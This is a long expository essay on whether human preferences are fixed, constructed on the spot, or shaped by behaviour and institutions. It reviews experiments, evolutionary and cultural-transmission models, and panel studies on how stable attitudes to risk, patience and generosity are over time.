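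The researchers concluded that people may construct their preferences for risk to suit the task. Some of the disagreement between tasks may be noise, since such tasks often give unreliable scores, but correcting for measurement error changed the results little. All the correlations were positive, and people's descriptions of their own attitudes to risk agree with one another much better than the tasks do, so there may be a general taste for risk that the tasks mostly fail to measure. Even then, a person's score on a single task would depend a good deal on the task.

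### Whether choosing changes what people like

If people make later answers fit earlier ones, choosing something should make them like it more. Psychologists have tested this since 1956 with the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades psychologists took this as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

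In 2010 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen proved that the experiment would show the same spread even if nobody's preferences changed. They assumed only that ratings measure preferences imperfectly and that preferences at least partly guide choices.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a woman's true liking for a blue mug is 6 and for a red mug 4, and neither ever changes. Each time she rates a mug, her rating is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. One time in four, she will rate both mugs 5. The experimenter sees the tie and asks her to choose, and she takes the blue mug because she likes it more. When she rates the mugs again, her ratings will on average be 6 and 4, so the chosen mug has gained a point and the rejected mug has lost one. If she picked the better mug only three times in four, the average ratings would be 5.5 for the chosen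 mug and 4.5 for the rejected one, still a point apart. The ratings move apart even though her preference stays the same, because her choice gives the experimenter information that was missing from the first ratings.

The remedy is a comparison group that rates everything twice before choosing. The choice cannot have caused any spread between those two ratings, so researchers can subtract it from the spread in the usual group. Chen and Risen did find such a spread in people who had not yet chosen. Later experiments with a comparison group have generally still found that choosing changes ratings, though by less than the old method suggested. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people to choose between holiday destinations that they believed had flashed up too quickly to read. No destinations had appeared, so the choices could not reveal a preference,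 yet people afterwards gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) report in *Constructive Alignment* that, in the later research, choices changed preferences most often when the preferences were already weak or uncertain. That fits the idea that people consult their past choices when they have little other evidence of what they prefer.

### If there was nothing stored

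Taken strictly, the constructive view undermines both the view that preferences are fixed and the view that other people's behaviour changes them. If the tenant had no price for quiet in January, an economist cannot hold that price fixed until July, and the neighbour's playing cannot have changed it. The drop from 20 pounds to 5 may be due as much to how someone asked as to six months of piano music.

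The person who asks the question also takes on a responsibility, since on this view asking helps to form the answer. Governments sometimes value clean air or wetlands by asking people what they would pay for them. In an experiment Slovic describes, 41 per cent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. A government that asked only for prices would conclude that these people cared more about computers. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that designers of such surveys should see themselves as architects rather than archaeologists, and help respondents work through what matters to them before asking for a figure. Kanwal and Tran apply the same idea to AI systems that learn what people want by asking them or watching them choose.

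The strict version goes further than the experiments support. Nearly all of Ariely's students preferred the keyboard to the trackball, whatever their social security number. In one of the noise experiments, people with high anchors demanded much more money to hear the sound, but ranked it no worse than others did on a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. These people's preferences were steady enough to produce the same order under different anchors, but they seem to have lacked a firm rate of exchange between unlike things, such as noise and money. Prices depend on that rate, and so do choices between a good chance of winning a little and a small chance of winning a lot. A seller can therefore more reliably learn which of two wines a customer prefers than how much more to charge for it.

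### Are familiar things different?

The usual reply is that laboratory bets and electronic screams are strange, while people already know what they think of familiar things like coffee. Slovic accepts much of this, and applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In *The Instability of Preferences*, Bronk and Beckert (2022) argue that markets and social norms help to construct what people want, but they too make an exception for very basic necessities.

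Some evidence supports the reply. The Amsterdam students, most of whom had presumably bought wine before, ignored the die. Slovic also reports that economists finally eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Plott would say these people had discovered their preferences, but they may equally have learned to keep their answers consistent once inconsistency became expensive.

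The die may have had no effect because the Amsterdam students rolled their own anchors and could see that the price was pure chance. Familiarity seems a weaker explanation, since the business students had priced wine too and their anchors changed their prices a great deal. Nine rounds of the unpleasant sound also made it thoroughly familiar without weakening the first anchor's effect. Ariely and colleagues cite a study by Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff in which people priced small and large quantities of familiar goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The gap between the two prices was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when different people priced one each. Even people who have bought toilet paper all their lives apparently need to compare two quantities to judge what the extra rolls are worth.

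Experience therefore seems to help most when it includes practice at the same trade-off. Someone who buys the same coffee every morning has decided that it is worth the price, and has had many chances to regret that decision. The tenant had heard plenty of piano music by July, but had probably never before had to say what a month without it was worth.

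## The case that preferences and behaviour shape each other

The tenant may also have come to like the piano after hearing it every evening. In this third view, people have real preferences that guide what they do, as Becker thought, but what they do also helps form the preferences of the people around them.

The economist Samuel Bowles set out a version of this view in his 1998 survey *Endogenous Preferences*. Every society has ways of deciding who gets what, such as markets, inheritance, family duty and allocation by the state. Bowles argued that these also determine whom people meet, on what terms, to do which tasks and for what reward, and that people pick up tastes and values as a result. He compared acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which people mostly do without meaning to. The linguist William Labov had concluded from studying changes in Philadelphia speech that people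 learn their basic way of speaking from friends and rivals, not from teachers or radio announcers.

### Five ways institutions might form tastes

Bowles identified five channels.

- Institutions affect how people see a choice. In Rwanda, custom obliged families to share inherited land with relatives who had too little, but the obligation lapsed for land that a family had bought.
- They affect people's motives. When researchers raised the prospect of payment for hosting a nuclear waste site, Swiss citizens became less willing to accept one.
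- They affect which norms survive. Households in the central highlands of Peru once owed their village labour on roads and irrigation. In the early twentieth century many villagers left to work in distant mines and sent money instead, and in time the village could enforce neither the labour nor the payments.
- They set people's daily tasks. Swedish workers whose jobs became more passive between 1968 and 1974 also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.
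- They affect how children grow up. Researchers who compared 79 mostly non-literate societies could predict fairly well from how a society got its food whether it raised children mainly to comply or to assert themselves.

Not all of these cases show that preferences changed. The Rwandan buyers may have felt the same about their relatives as before but thought that a different rule applied to bought land. The Peruvian villagers may have stopped working on the roads because nobody could make them. Bowles proposed a stricter test, under which a preference has changed only if the new behaviour follows people into settings other than the one that produced it. By that test, there is little support for the claim that framing changes preferences. The same groups of experimental subjects act selfishly in market games and generously in bargaining games, which suggests that markets bring out a motive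 people already had. Bowles knew of no evidence that choices made under a market's influence persist once that influence is gone.

The studies of work provide stronger evidence. Over three decades the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his collaborators found that people who direct their own work also value self-direction in their leisure and in their children. The pattern held in a study of male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland. Independent-minded people might choose independent jobs, so Kohn's group also followed the same people over time, estimated the influence in each direction, and found that personality and job affected each other. The Swedish study offers a further check because many employers were redesigning jobs during the period it covered, so the changes in jobs did not just reflect what workers wanted.

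People also seem to learn values from the work that others around them do. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton found that herders valued independence more than farmers did. But farmers who lived in mainly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much, by his measure, as farmers in mainly farming tribes, a difference that their own work cannot explain.

### How one person's taste moves

Familiarity is the simplest mechanism. People tend to like something more after repeated exposure, even without a reward, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Habit is closely related. In Stigler and Becker's account, a habit builds skill without changing a person's underlying preferences, but Bowles thought a liking that begins with repetition can become a lasting reason to act, and so part of those preferences.

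People also come to value what has worked for them. In an experiment Bowles describes, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours. Afterwards, people's views had shifted on how best to organise a group, and also on family and way of life, which had nothing to do with the tasks.

Adopting a norm is less direct. The psychologist Leon Festinger gave the example of a factory worker who becomes a foreman. The worker's new job is to give orders, which clashes with opinions he formed while taking them. Festinger expected him to ease the discomfort by adopting other foremen's opinions, since he can change his opinions more easily than his job. Those opinions may then also guide him outside the factory.

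The mechanisms could explain almost any change when described this loosely, and Michael and Becker made the same complaint about explanations based on changing tastes. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turned some of the mechanisms into formulas that make different predictions. They considered a person who receives a series of recommendations, such as videos. Their model describes the person's taste and each video with numbers, and the person rates a video more highly the better the two match.

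It is easiest to follow with a single number for sport, where 1 stands for a sports video and a negative taste means dislike. The familiarity rule is

new taste = old taste + g × (video − old taste),

where g is the speed of change. Suppose g is 0.1 and a viewer starts at −0.5. The first sports video closes a tenth of the gap of 1.5, which brings her to −0.35. After four videos she is just above zero, and after ten she is at about 0.48. It makes no difference to this rule whether she enjoyed any of them.

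In the rule for reward, it matters a great deal. The rule depends on surprise, s, which is positive when a video is better than her recent experience led her to expect and negative when it is worse:

new taste = old taste + g × |s| × (target − old taste).

Her taste moves towards the sport video, at 1, after a good surprise and towards its opposite, at −1, after a bad one. Suppose her taste is now 0.5. A good surprise of 0.5 raises it by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, to 0.525. A bad surprise of the same size lowers it by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.5, to 0.425. The bad surprise changes her taste three times as much because her taste is three times as far from −1 as from 1.

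Curmei and colleagues simulated a system that recommends videos and learns from a viewer's ratings. Under the familiarity rule, her ratings stay fairly steady even as the videos change, because her taste shifts with them. If the system keeps showing the same video, her taste settles on it. Under the reward rule, her interest goes up and down. A good video raises her taste for its kind, so the next one pleases her more, until her expectations catch up. A slight disappointment then lowers that taste, which makes the next video more disappointing, and she loses interest until something else surprises her.

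They also modelled hedonic adaptation, the tendency of satisfaction to return to its usual level after a change. Their rule pulls taste back towards a fixed baseline no matter what the person watches. When it is combined with either of the other rules, it keeps taste closer to the baseline but doesn't stop the drift or the swings.

Curmei and colleagues did not test any of this on real viewers. They found no record in the psychological literature of swings like those the reward rule produces, which may mean that the rule is wrong. But someone with years of ratings could check whether the ratings stay steady, swing or return to a baseline. Curmei and colleagues also used the formulas to criticise an earlier model for letting a person's interest in one kind of content grow without limit, which doesn't happen in real people.

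### A loop in two equations

These rules describe how behaviour changes taste. To close the loop, taste must also change behaviour.

Imagine that a year of free piano lessons has led 80 per cent of the households in a town to play in the evenings, although only 20 per cent really want to. Then the lessons end. Let T be the share of households that want to play and S the share that do. People who hear a lot of playing gradually come to want to play, and people who play without wanting to gradually stop. In each period,

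change in T = a × (S − T)

change in S = b × (T − S),

where a is the speed at which taste follows behaviour and b the speed at which behaviour follows taste. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.3. In the first period the gap between S and T is 0.6, so T rises by 0.06 and S falls by 0.18. An economist who treats tastes as fixed sets a to zero, which keeps T at 20 per cent.

| Period | Want to play (T) | Play (S) | Forecast of S with fixed tastes |
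|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 26% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 32% | 45% | 41% |
| 5 | 34% | 38% | 30% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% | 22% |
| In the end | 35% | 35% | 20% |

We can find the end point without working through the periods. Multiply the change in T by b and the change in S by a. The results are equal and opposite, so the sum bT + aS never changes. In the end T and S are equal, and their common value must be

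(bT₀ + aS₀) / (a + b),

where T₀ and S₀ are the starting shares. Here that is (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) / 0.4, or 0.35.

Taste and behaviour move only towards each other and stop wherever they meet, so the final share of households that play depends on how many played at the start. If the lessons had persuaded only 40 per cent of households to play, the town would have settled at 25 per cent. Each extra ten points at the start raises the final share by two and a half points, because a / (a + b) is a quarter, whereas with fixed tastes the lessons would have no lasting effect.

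That gain is no longer permanent, though, if taste also drifts back towards a baseline of 20 per cent, as it would under hedonic adaptation. The town then always ends at 20 per cent, however weak the drift. If taste closes only a hundredth of the gap to the baseline in each period, the town first settles near 35 per cent, then takes about 90 periods to lose half of what it gained.

Preferences and institutions can also shape each other. Ben-Ner and Putterman (1997), in *Values and Institutions in Economic Analysis*, argue that people's values help to determine what it costs to run an economy. Traders who would cheat whenever it was profitable need contracts, monitoring and penalties, while honest traders can do without some of these. If those arrangements in turn affect how far people trust one another, more than one combination of trust and enforcement can be stable. Bowles illustrated this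 with Avner Greif's research on medieval Mediterranean trade. The Maghribi traders relied on their community to punish cheats, while the Genoese were too individualistic for that and developed third-party enforcement. Bowles suggested that high trust with loose contracts and low trust with strict ones could each sustain itself, and that an outside shock might move a society from one to the other.

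### Which preferences spread

A population's preferences can change even if each adult's stay fixed, because some preferences may spread to more of the next generation than others. After studying a Mexican village, Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby concluded that every stable society contains misfits, and that when a new economy develops, some of them are suited to it. In their account, these people become leaders and gain influence over laws and schools, through which they shape the character of later generations.

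For decades, economists took the mix of preferences in a population as given (Alger 2023, *Evolutionarily stable preferences*). In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach to explain that mix. In this approach, people act on their preferences, their actions bring them material gains or losses, and preferences become more common if the people who hold them do well materially. A preference can therefore spread even if it makes people care about something other than their own gain.

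Suppose one person proposes how to divide 10 pounds with another, either five each or eight for the proposer and two for the responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Selfish people accept two pounds, but proud people hate unfairness enough to refuse.

If proposers can tell who is proud, they offer proud people five pounds and selfish people two, because proud people would refuse two pounds even though refusing loses them money. Proud people never have to refuse, so they earn more, and pride spreads.

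If proposers cannot tell who is proud, pride cannot spread from a small start. While fewer than three people in eight are proud, a selfish proposer expects to earn more from the unequal offer. Selfish people then earn two pounds and proud people earn nothing, so pride dies out. Above three in eight, everyone gets the equal offer, and proud people do no better than selfish ones.

Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, used the approach to explain why people retaliate even though it is too late to prevent the harm. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya gave a more general treatment in 2007 for people who meet at random. They found that only behaviour that gives a pair the largest possible total payoff can survive when everyone can see everyone else's preferences, but that self-interested behaviour survives when nobody can.

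Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a small chance of seeing the other person's preferences perfectly could destabilise behaviour that was otherwise stable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on how much people learn when they get a glimpse of those preferences. If a glimpse reveals almost nothing, any strict equilibrium (a pattern of play in which anyone who changed course alone would do worse) remains stable however often glimpses occur.

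Who meets whom also matters, and Bowles thought institutions had much of their influence there. Suppose helping costs the helper 1 pound and gives the other person 4. In a well-mixed population, helpers and non-helpers are equally likely to receive help, so helpers are always a pound behind. Now suppose people spend a share d of their meetings with their own type and the rest with people at random. The share of meetings in which helpers receive help is then d higher than it is for non-helpers, so helpers come out ahead if 4 × d is more than 1. Helping therefore spreads if d is more than a quarter, as it might be in a village where helpful families live side by side.

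In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) let people choose their partners instead of fixing how often people with the same preferences meet. Two people can leave their current partners if they would both rather be with each other. Wang and Wu then ask which preferences earn people the most. Purely selfish people protect their own interests but can get stuck in arrangements where a pair earns much less than it could. People who care only about the pair's total avoid this waste, but others can exploit them because they are as happy to get two pounds out of ten as eight.

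People with either of two kinds of preference that combine these concerns always earn at least as much as people with any rival preference. People with the first kind insist on the largest total for the pair, and only then want as much of it as possible for themselves. Anyone who gets a poor share can leave, find someone similar and split the total equally. People with the second kind, whom Wang and Wu call parochial, care about the pair's total only when their partner is of their own kind, and get nothing they value from a partnership with anyone else.

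When preferences are hidden, only parochial preferences, which involve full cooperation within a group and no concern for anyone outside it, keep their advantage. Someone who wants a fair split may hesitate to leave a bad partner, because the next one may be a different type and behave worse. Parochial people already get nothing they value from outsiders, so they lose nothing by meeting another outsider.

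All these results depend on how people turn preferences into actions. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises such models for assuming that people always play an equilibrium given their preferences, which artificially restricts their strategies. In the game with 10 pounds, someone might follow the rule "refuse low offers" without feeling any pride. If proposers recognised the rule, that person would earn as much as a proud one. The rule's success would explain why people refuse low offers, but not what they want.

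In *Endogenous Preferences and Social-Dilemma Institutions*, Poulsen and Poulsen studied how preferences evolve when everyone gains from cooperation but each person is tempted to let the others do the work. Under a wide range of rules for such settings, evolution leaves a mix of selfish, altruistic and reciprocating people. Which preferences last, and in what proportions, depends on the rules.

### Parents, peers and minorities

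Children also learn preferences from people who try to teach them. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, modelled parents who want the best for their children but judge what is best by their own tastes. Musical parents therefore want musical children, and spend time and money on raising them. If the parents fail, the child copies someone at random from the rest of society. A child in a musical family grows up musical with probability

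d + (1 − d) × q,

where d is the chance that the parents succeed and q is the share of musical people in society.

Parents in a minority have to work harder to pass on their taste than parents in the majority, whose children will probably pick it up anyway. Suppose 20 per cent of families are musical, and every parent's chance of passing on their taste directly is half the share of people with the other taste. Musical parents then succeed 40 per cent of the time and other parents 10 per cent. If children whose parents fail copy someone at random, a child in a musical family grows up musical with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52 per cent, and a child in another family with probability 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent. In the next generation, about 25 per cent of people are musical.

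The share keeps rising until the two groups try equally hard, which here happens at one half. If the other parents cared three times as much as musical parents about passing on their taste, the musical share would settle at a quarter. Neither group disappears, whatever the starting mix. In a model where a taste spreads only because the people who have it raise more children, one taste eventually replaces the other.

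Minorities lose this protection in another version of the model, where a child takes up the parents' taste at home only if an outside role model, such as a teacher, shares it. A small group then has little success in passing on its taste, however hard its parents try. When both groups care equally, the musical group dies out if it starts at 20 per cent of the population and takes over if it starts at 60 per cent. The starting point matters more here than in the town with the free lessons, where starting with more players meant ending with somewhat more.

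Ethnic and religious traits persist across generations. Bisin and Verdier, in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, call the evidence for this pervasive and say it motivated much of the research. This persistence is therefore weak support for the model, which economists developed partly to explain it. A better test would check whether parents try harder to pass on their traits where their group is small. More recent work, which Bisin and Verdier (2023) survey in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, adds feedback between culture and institutions, so the traits children acquire help shape the institutions that later children grow up with.

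### How fast is fast enough to matter?

Many of the models assume how fast preferences change instead of measuring it. Curmei and colleagues chose the speeds for their simulations. Wang and Wu assume that people finish choosing partners and settling how to behave before the mix of preferences changes noticeably. In Bisin and Verdier's model of changing preferences, children acquire a taste while growing up and then keep it for life, so every adult has fixed preferences, as Becker assumed.

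Some preferences may have changed so slowly that nearly everyone can treat them as fixed. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, trace people's attitudes to risk and waiting back to life as hunter-gatherers. An economist predicting how much people will save over the next ten years can ignore evolution that slow, though attitudes may still change for other reasons.

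Even fairly fast changes in taste can be hard to see over short periods. In the town with the free lessons, the forecast based on fixed tastes is exactly right after one period, because behaviour responds to the tastes people had at the start. The forecast is wrong by about two percentage points after two periods, which an ordinary survey could easily miss, and by 13 after ten. An economist who checked it early would conclude that tastes had not changed, although the share of households that wanted to play had already risen by half.

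Slow change in taste can matter in the long run too, because its effect depends on its speed relative to that of behaviour. If a falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while b stays at 0.3, people stop playing long before their tastes can adjust, and the town settles at about 22 per cent, close to the forecast of 20. But if b also falls tenfold, to 0.03, the town still ends at 35 per cent and takes ten times as long to get there. Behaviour can adjust this slowly when it depends on things people rarely change, such as where they live or what they trained to do.

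Researchers also need to know whether a new taste lasts. Bowles wrote that we do not yet know how persistent traits are once people leave the setting that produced them. In the town, the share of households that play could stay at 35 per cent permanently or slowly return to 20, depending on whether the taste lasts.

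## How stable measured preferences are over the years

Researchers can estimate how fast preferences change from panel studies, in which the same people answer the same questions year after year. These studies mostly cover broad attitudes, such as willingness to take risks, patience and concern for others. Between surveys, participants get older, change jobs, marry or fall ill, but the researchers don't try to change their preferences.

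Attitudes to risk have by far the most data. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 panels with 358 measures of appetite for risk and 579,114 respondents. In some measures, people describe themselves, for instance by saying how willing they generally are to take risks. In others, they report how often they do something risky, such as drinking or smoking. The rest are behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. For each measure, Bagaïni and colleagues calculated test-retest correlations, which show how closely people's earlier and later scores agree. The correlation is 1 if people's relative positions stay exactly the same, and 0 if earlier scores don't help predict later ones.

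### Telling change from error

A correlation below 1 may mean that people have changed, or only that the measure is poor. *Challenges in Research on Preferences and Personality Traits* (Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2017) describes an experiment on bets with unknown odds, which people might dislike, seek out or treat like any other bet. When people took the test twice in a row, only 75 per cent of choices showed the same attitude both times. After two months, 57 per cent did, so much of the apparent change may be measurement error.

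Bagaïni and colleagues used the time between tests to separate the two causes. Random error does the same damage whether the tests are a month or ten years apart, whereas real change builds up. In their model, the correlation after t years is

reliability × (1 − c × (1 − s^t)).

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. The term c is the share of those reliable differences that comes from things that can change, and s is how strongly those things carry over from one year to the next. When t is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the correlation equals the reliability. As t grows, s^t shrinks towards zero and the bracket falls towards 1 − c, the share that comes from things that never change.

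Suppose, using invented values, that c is 0.5 and s is 0.8, and that a researcher measures the same attitude with a good questionnaire and a poor lottery task.

| Years between tests | Questionnaire (reliability 0.60) | Lottery task (reliability 0.25) | Lottery task if nobody changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

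The reliabilities in the table are close to those estimated from real data. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for reports of how often people do risky things, and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Reliability for the reports of how often people do risky things ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour. Investment tasks were the most reliable group of behavioural tasks, but their reliability was only 0.33.

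Lottery tasks have a reliability of 0.25, so their test-retest correlation cannot exceed 0.25 even if no preference changes. A low correlation on a lottery task is therefore no evidence that people have changed. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018), an earlier and smaller review, found correlations after five years of about 0.2 for lottery choices and 0.5 for self-descriptions. These are 80 and 82 per cent of the highest correlations that the two measures could produce, so the gap between them does not show that people's betting changed more than their view of themselves. The close match between the percentages is partly luck, because the lottery figure is very uncertain. Still, Bagaïni and colleagues also found that the pattern of change was similar for all three kinds of measure once they had allowed for error.

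"Error" in the model includes misread questions, moods and anything else that changes an answer on one occasion without lasting. If people put a preference together on the spot from whatever comes to mind, much of the result will be error in the model too. The tasks' low reliability therefore fits the view that people construct their preferences about as well as it fits the view that lotteries are a bad way to measure preferences people already have.

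### Age, habits and disagreement between measures

Bagaïni and colleagues found that the correlations fell substantially over longer gaps, but that a good deal of stability remained. For self-descriptions, most of the fall seems to happen early. Mata and colleagues found that the correlation for self-descriptions stayed near 0.5 between five and ten years. This is a little below the correlation of about 0.6 for major personality traits over ten years, and above the 0.35 to 0.4 for measures such as life satisfaction and self-esteem.

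People's self-descriptions are more stable in middle age than in youth or old age. The same is true of how much they smoke, drink and take drugs. The stability of scores on behavioural tasks did not visibly vary with age, but the scores contain so much error that a difference would be hard to detect.

These correlations don't show changes that affect everyone alike, as in the example of the three tenants whose valuations all halved. One such change is the growing caution that people report as they get older. Mata and colleagues compare this with intelligence, where people's rank among others their age hardly changes over decades, although reasoning and memory decline considerably in old age.

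How a person describes her appetite for risk and how she bets can each be stable over the years, yet barely related to each other. The average correlation between two measures of risk appetite, taken at the same time from the same people, was only 0.17. Self-descriptions correlated most strongly with one another, at 0.41, while measures of different kinds correlated at about 0.1 or less. Low reliability limits how closely two measures can agree, but a self-description with a reliability of 0.61 and a task with a reliability of 0.25 could still correlate at 0.39 if they measured the same thing. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed.

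Some of the disagreement comes from things other than taste. Someone without a car cannot report much risky driving. Smoking may look so stable because addiction keeps people smoking, which makes the 0.91 weak evidence about preferences.

### Patience and generosity

Economists have less data on patience, but better evidence that it is stable. *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences* (Salamanca, 2018) used a yearly survey in which people in Dutch households rated statements about money and the future, such as one about sacrificing well-being now to achieve something later. The raw correlation between one year and the next was about 0.70 for aversion to financial risk and 0.65 for patience.

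Over two years, the correlation would fall to 0.49 (0.70 × 0.70) if the gap between 0.70 and 1 came entirely from real change at a constant yearly rate, but it would stay at 0.70 if the gap came entirely from error, because a longer wait does not add error. Salamanca's estimates imply a two-year correlation of about 0.68. Dividing 0.68 by 0.70 removes the error and gives a true year-to-year correlation of 0.97 for risk aversion. For patience it is 0.98. About a third of the variation in people's answers was error. A strict statistical test rejected perfect stability for risk aversion, and the results for patience depended on the test, but Salamanca concluded that both change so slowly that economists can treat them as stable over a few years.

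Those findings rest on self-descriptions, whereas Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, used real money. In 2007 and again in 2008, they asked visitors to a Boston centre that helped people on low incomes with their tax returns to make 22 choices between 50 dollars later and a smaller sum sooner. One in ten visitors received what they had chosen in one of the 22. As a group, visitors chose almost identically in the two years. Among the 203 people who took part both times and answered consistently, 73 per cent of choices were the same, and the correlation between the two years' choices was 0.46.

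Meier and Sprenger also calculated the correlation they would expect if nobody's patience had changed but people sometimes chose by mistake, and it depended heavily on the assumed error rate. With the rate they had estimated from their own data, the expected correlation was only 0.09, probably because they had estimated that rate as if everyone were equally patient, which counted real differences between people as error. With a lower rate, closer to those in earlier studies, it was 0.45. Fixed patience and a moderate number of mistakes could therefore account for nearly everything they saw.

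The evidence on generosity, trust and cooperation is much thinner. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, found only one study with more than 100 people that reported how well their choices in games measuring these preferences correlated over time. It followed 196 Vietnamese people for six years and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.28. Even these low figures may overstate stability, since researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up their results or get them published.

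Chuang and Schechter also followed households in rural Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. People's answers to survey questions about social preferences were very stable, but their choices in games about risk were unrelated from one round to another, and their choices in games about patience and generosity were only weakly related. The games often differed between rounds, which would lower the correlations. They may also have been too hard for the participants, half of whom had no more than five years of schooling. Chuang and Schechter suggest that simpler experiments would have worked better.

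### An average with variation around it

Economic theorists usually assume that each person has a single, unchanging attitude to risk, and treat any departure from it as noise. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (2018), Schildberg-Hörisch argues that attitudes to risk persist but change too much for this assumption to hold. She proposes describing a person's risk preference as a distribution, with a fairly stable average and systematic variation around it. The average may drift over a lifetime or shift after a disaster, and stress, emotion or a lapse of self-control may temporarily move the person away from it.

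Suppose a woman's willingness to take risks averages 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but drops to 3 when she is stressed. Her brother's averages 4. If a researcher asks her on a stressful day, she will look more cautious than her brother, even though her average over the year is higher. The researcher will attribute the drop to error unless they also record stress, which may let them predict her answer.

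Parenthood may cause a longer deviation of this kind. *Personal Life Events and the Stability of Preferences* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) describes a German study in which people called themselves less willing to take risks even before their first child was born. They remained more cautious for a few years, then became roughly as willing to take risks as they had been before.

The proposal suits repeated decisions better than single ones. Someone who decides every month how much to save will decide on some good days and some bad ones, so her average preference is a reasonable guide to how much she will save in total. It is a worse guide to whether she will sell all her shares on the afternoon of a crash. Like any model of changing preferences, the proposal also needs rules for what changes people's preferences and by how much. Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch acknowledged in 2017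 that economists had no overall theory of how preferences change.

### Crises, disasters and family life

A large shock might change people faster than ordinary years do. Chuang and Schechter review studies with conflicting results. Many found no change in attitudes to risk or in patience after people lost income, became unemployed or fell ill. In Malawi, neither a death in the family nor a shortfall in income affected patience. But other researchers found that people became more selfish and less willing to take risks during the Great Recession, and that Thai villagers grew more cautious after droughts, floods and business failures. The Paraguayan households that Chuang and Schechter studied themselves behaved much the same in experiments after thefts and losses of income, though those hit by illness gave away somewhat less.

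More common events change preferences only slightly. Bokern and colleagues tested 4,282 Dutch adults and used official registers to identify those who had recently married, divorced or had a first child. Almost all the differences they found were in people whose event had happened within the past year, and even these depended on the measure. The newly divorced took fewer risks in one paid task but not in another, and did not describe themselves as more cautious. With three events and several measures of each preference, a few such differences could easily arise by chance.

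A study during the pandemic gives an even clearer reason not to rely on one measure. For *On the Stability of Risk Preferences* (2021), Adema, Nikolka and colleagues surveyed students in Czechia, India, Mexico and Spain in 2019, and 303 of them answered the same questions again about a year into the pandemic. The students' average rating of their own willingness to take risks fell from 6.0 to 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when they decided how much of 100 euros to put into a bet with equal chances of losing the money and paying 2.5 times as much, the average rose from 42 euros to 48.

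Adema and colleagues suggest that the two measures cover different kinds of risk. In 2020, "taking risks" could mean catching a disease, so a student whose tastes hadn't changed might well have given a lower number because worse risks came to mind. The bet involved only money, at known odds. The pandemic also reached everyone, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Studies of wars and natural disasters tend to have the further problem that nobody measured people's preferences beforehand.

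Changes in financial circumstances can also look like changes in preference. In one study that Chuang and Schechter cite, Americans on low incomes were equally patient about other rewards before and after payday, but more impatient about money before it, probably because they were short of cash. In the 1970s, Americans began to demand larger rewards for waiting as inflation rose. Someone who expects prices to rise by 10 per cent needs 110 dollars next year to buy what 100 dollars buys today, however patient she is. Bokern and colleagues cite German evidence that married people describe themselves as less willing to take risks than single people do, but hold riskier investments, perhaps because a couple can better afford a loss.

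### How long a model can hold preferences fixed

Fixed attitudes to risk and time are a good approximation when forecasting the choices of a whole group over a year or two. As a group, the people at the Boston tax centre made nearly the same choices in both years, even though income had risen by at least 30 per cent for more than a quarter of those who came back and fallen by at least 30 per cent for a sixth. Meier and Sprenger could not predict from these income changes whose patience would appear to change.

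Treating an individual adult's preferences as fixed is reasonable for about five years, if the measure is good. If the true correlation from one year to the next is 0.97, as Salamanca estimated for aversion to financial risk, the correlation is 0.86 over five years and 0.74 over ten. The period should probably be shorter for teenagers and people in their twenties. A pension adviser who assessed a client's appetite for risk at 30 should assess it again at 50, because the client will probably have become more cautious, as people tend to between those ages.

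A single lottery score is a poor guide to an individual over any period. With a reliability of 0.25, the best estimate of a person's real position is a quarter as far from the average as the score, so a bank customer who scores 20 points above average is probably only about 5 points above it. If she scores 10 points below average next year, the bank has learned very little about whether she has changed. Averaging four tests on separate days would raise the reliability to about 0.57, if the errors on different days were unrelated. For generosity and trust, researchers have too few repeated measurements to recommend any period.

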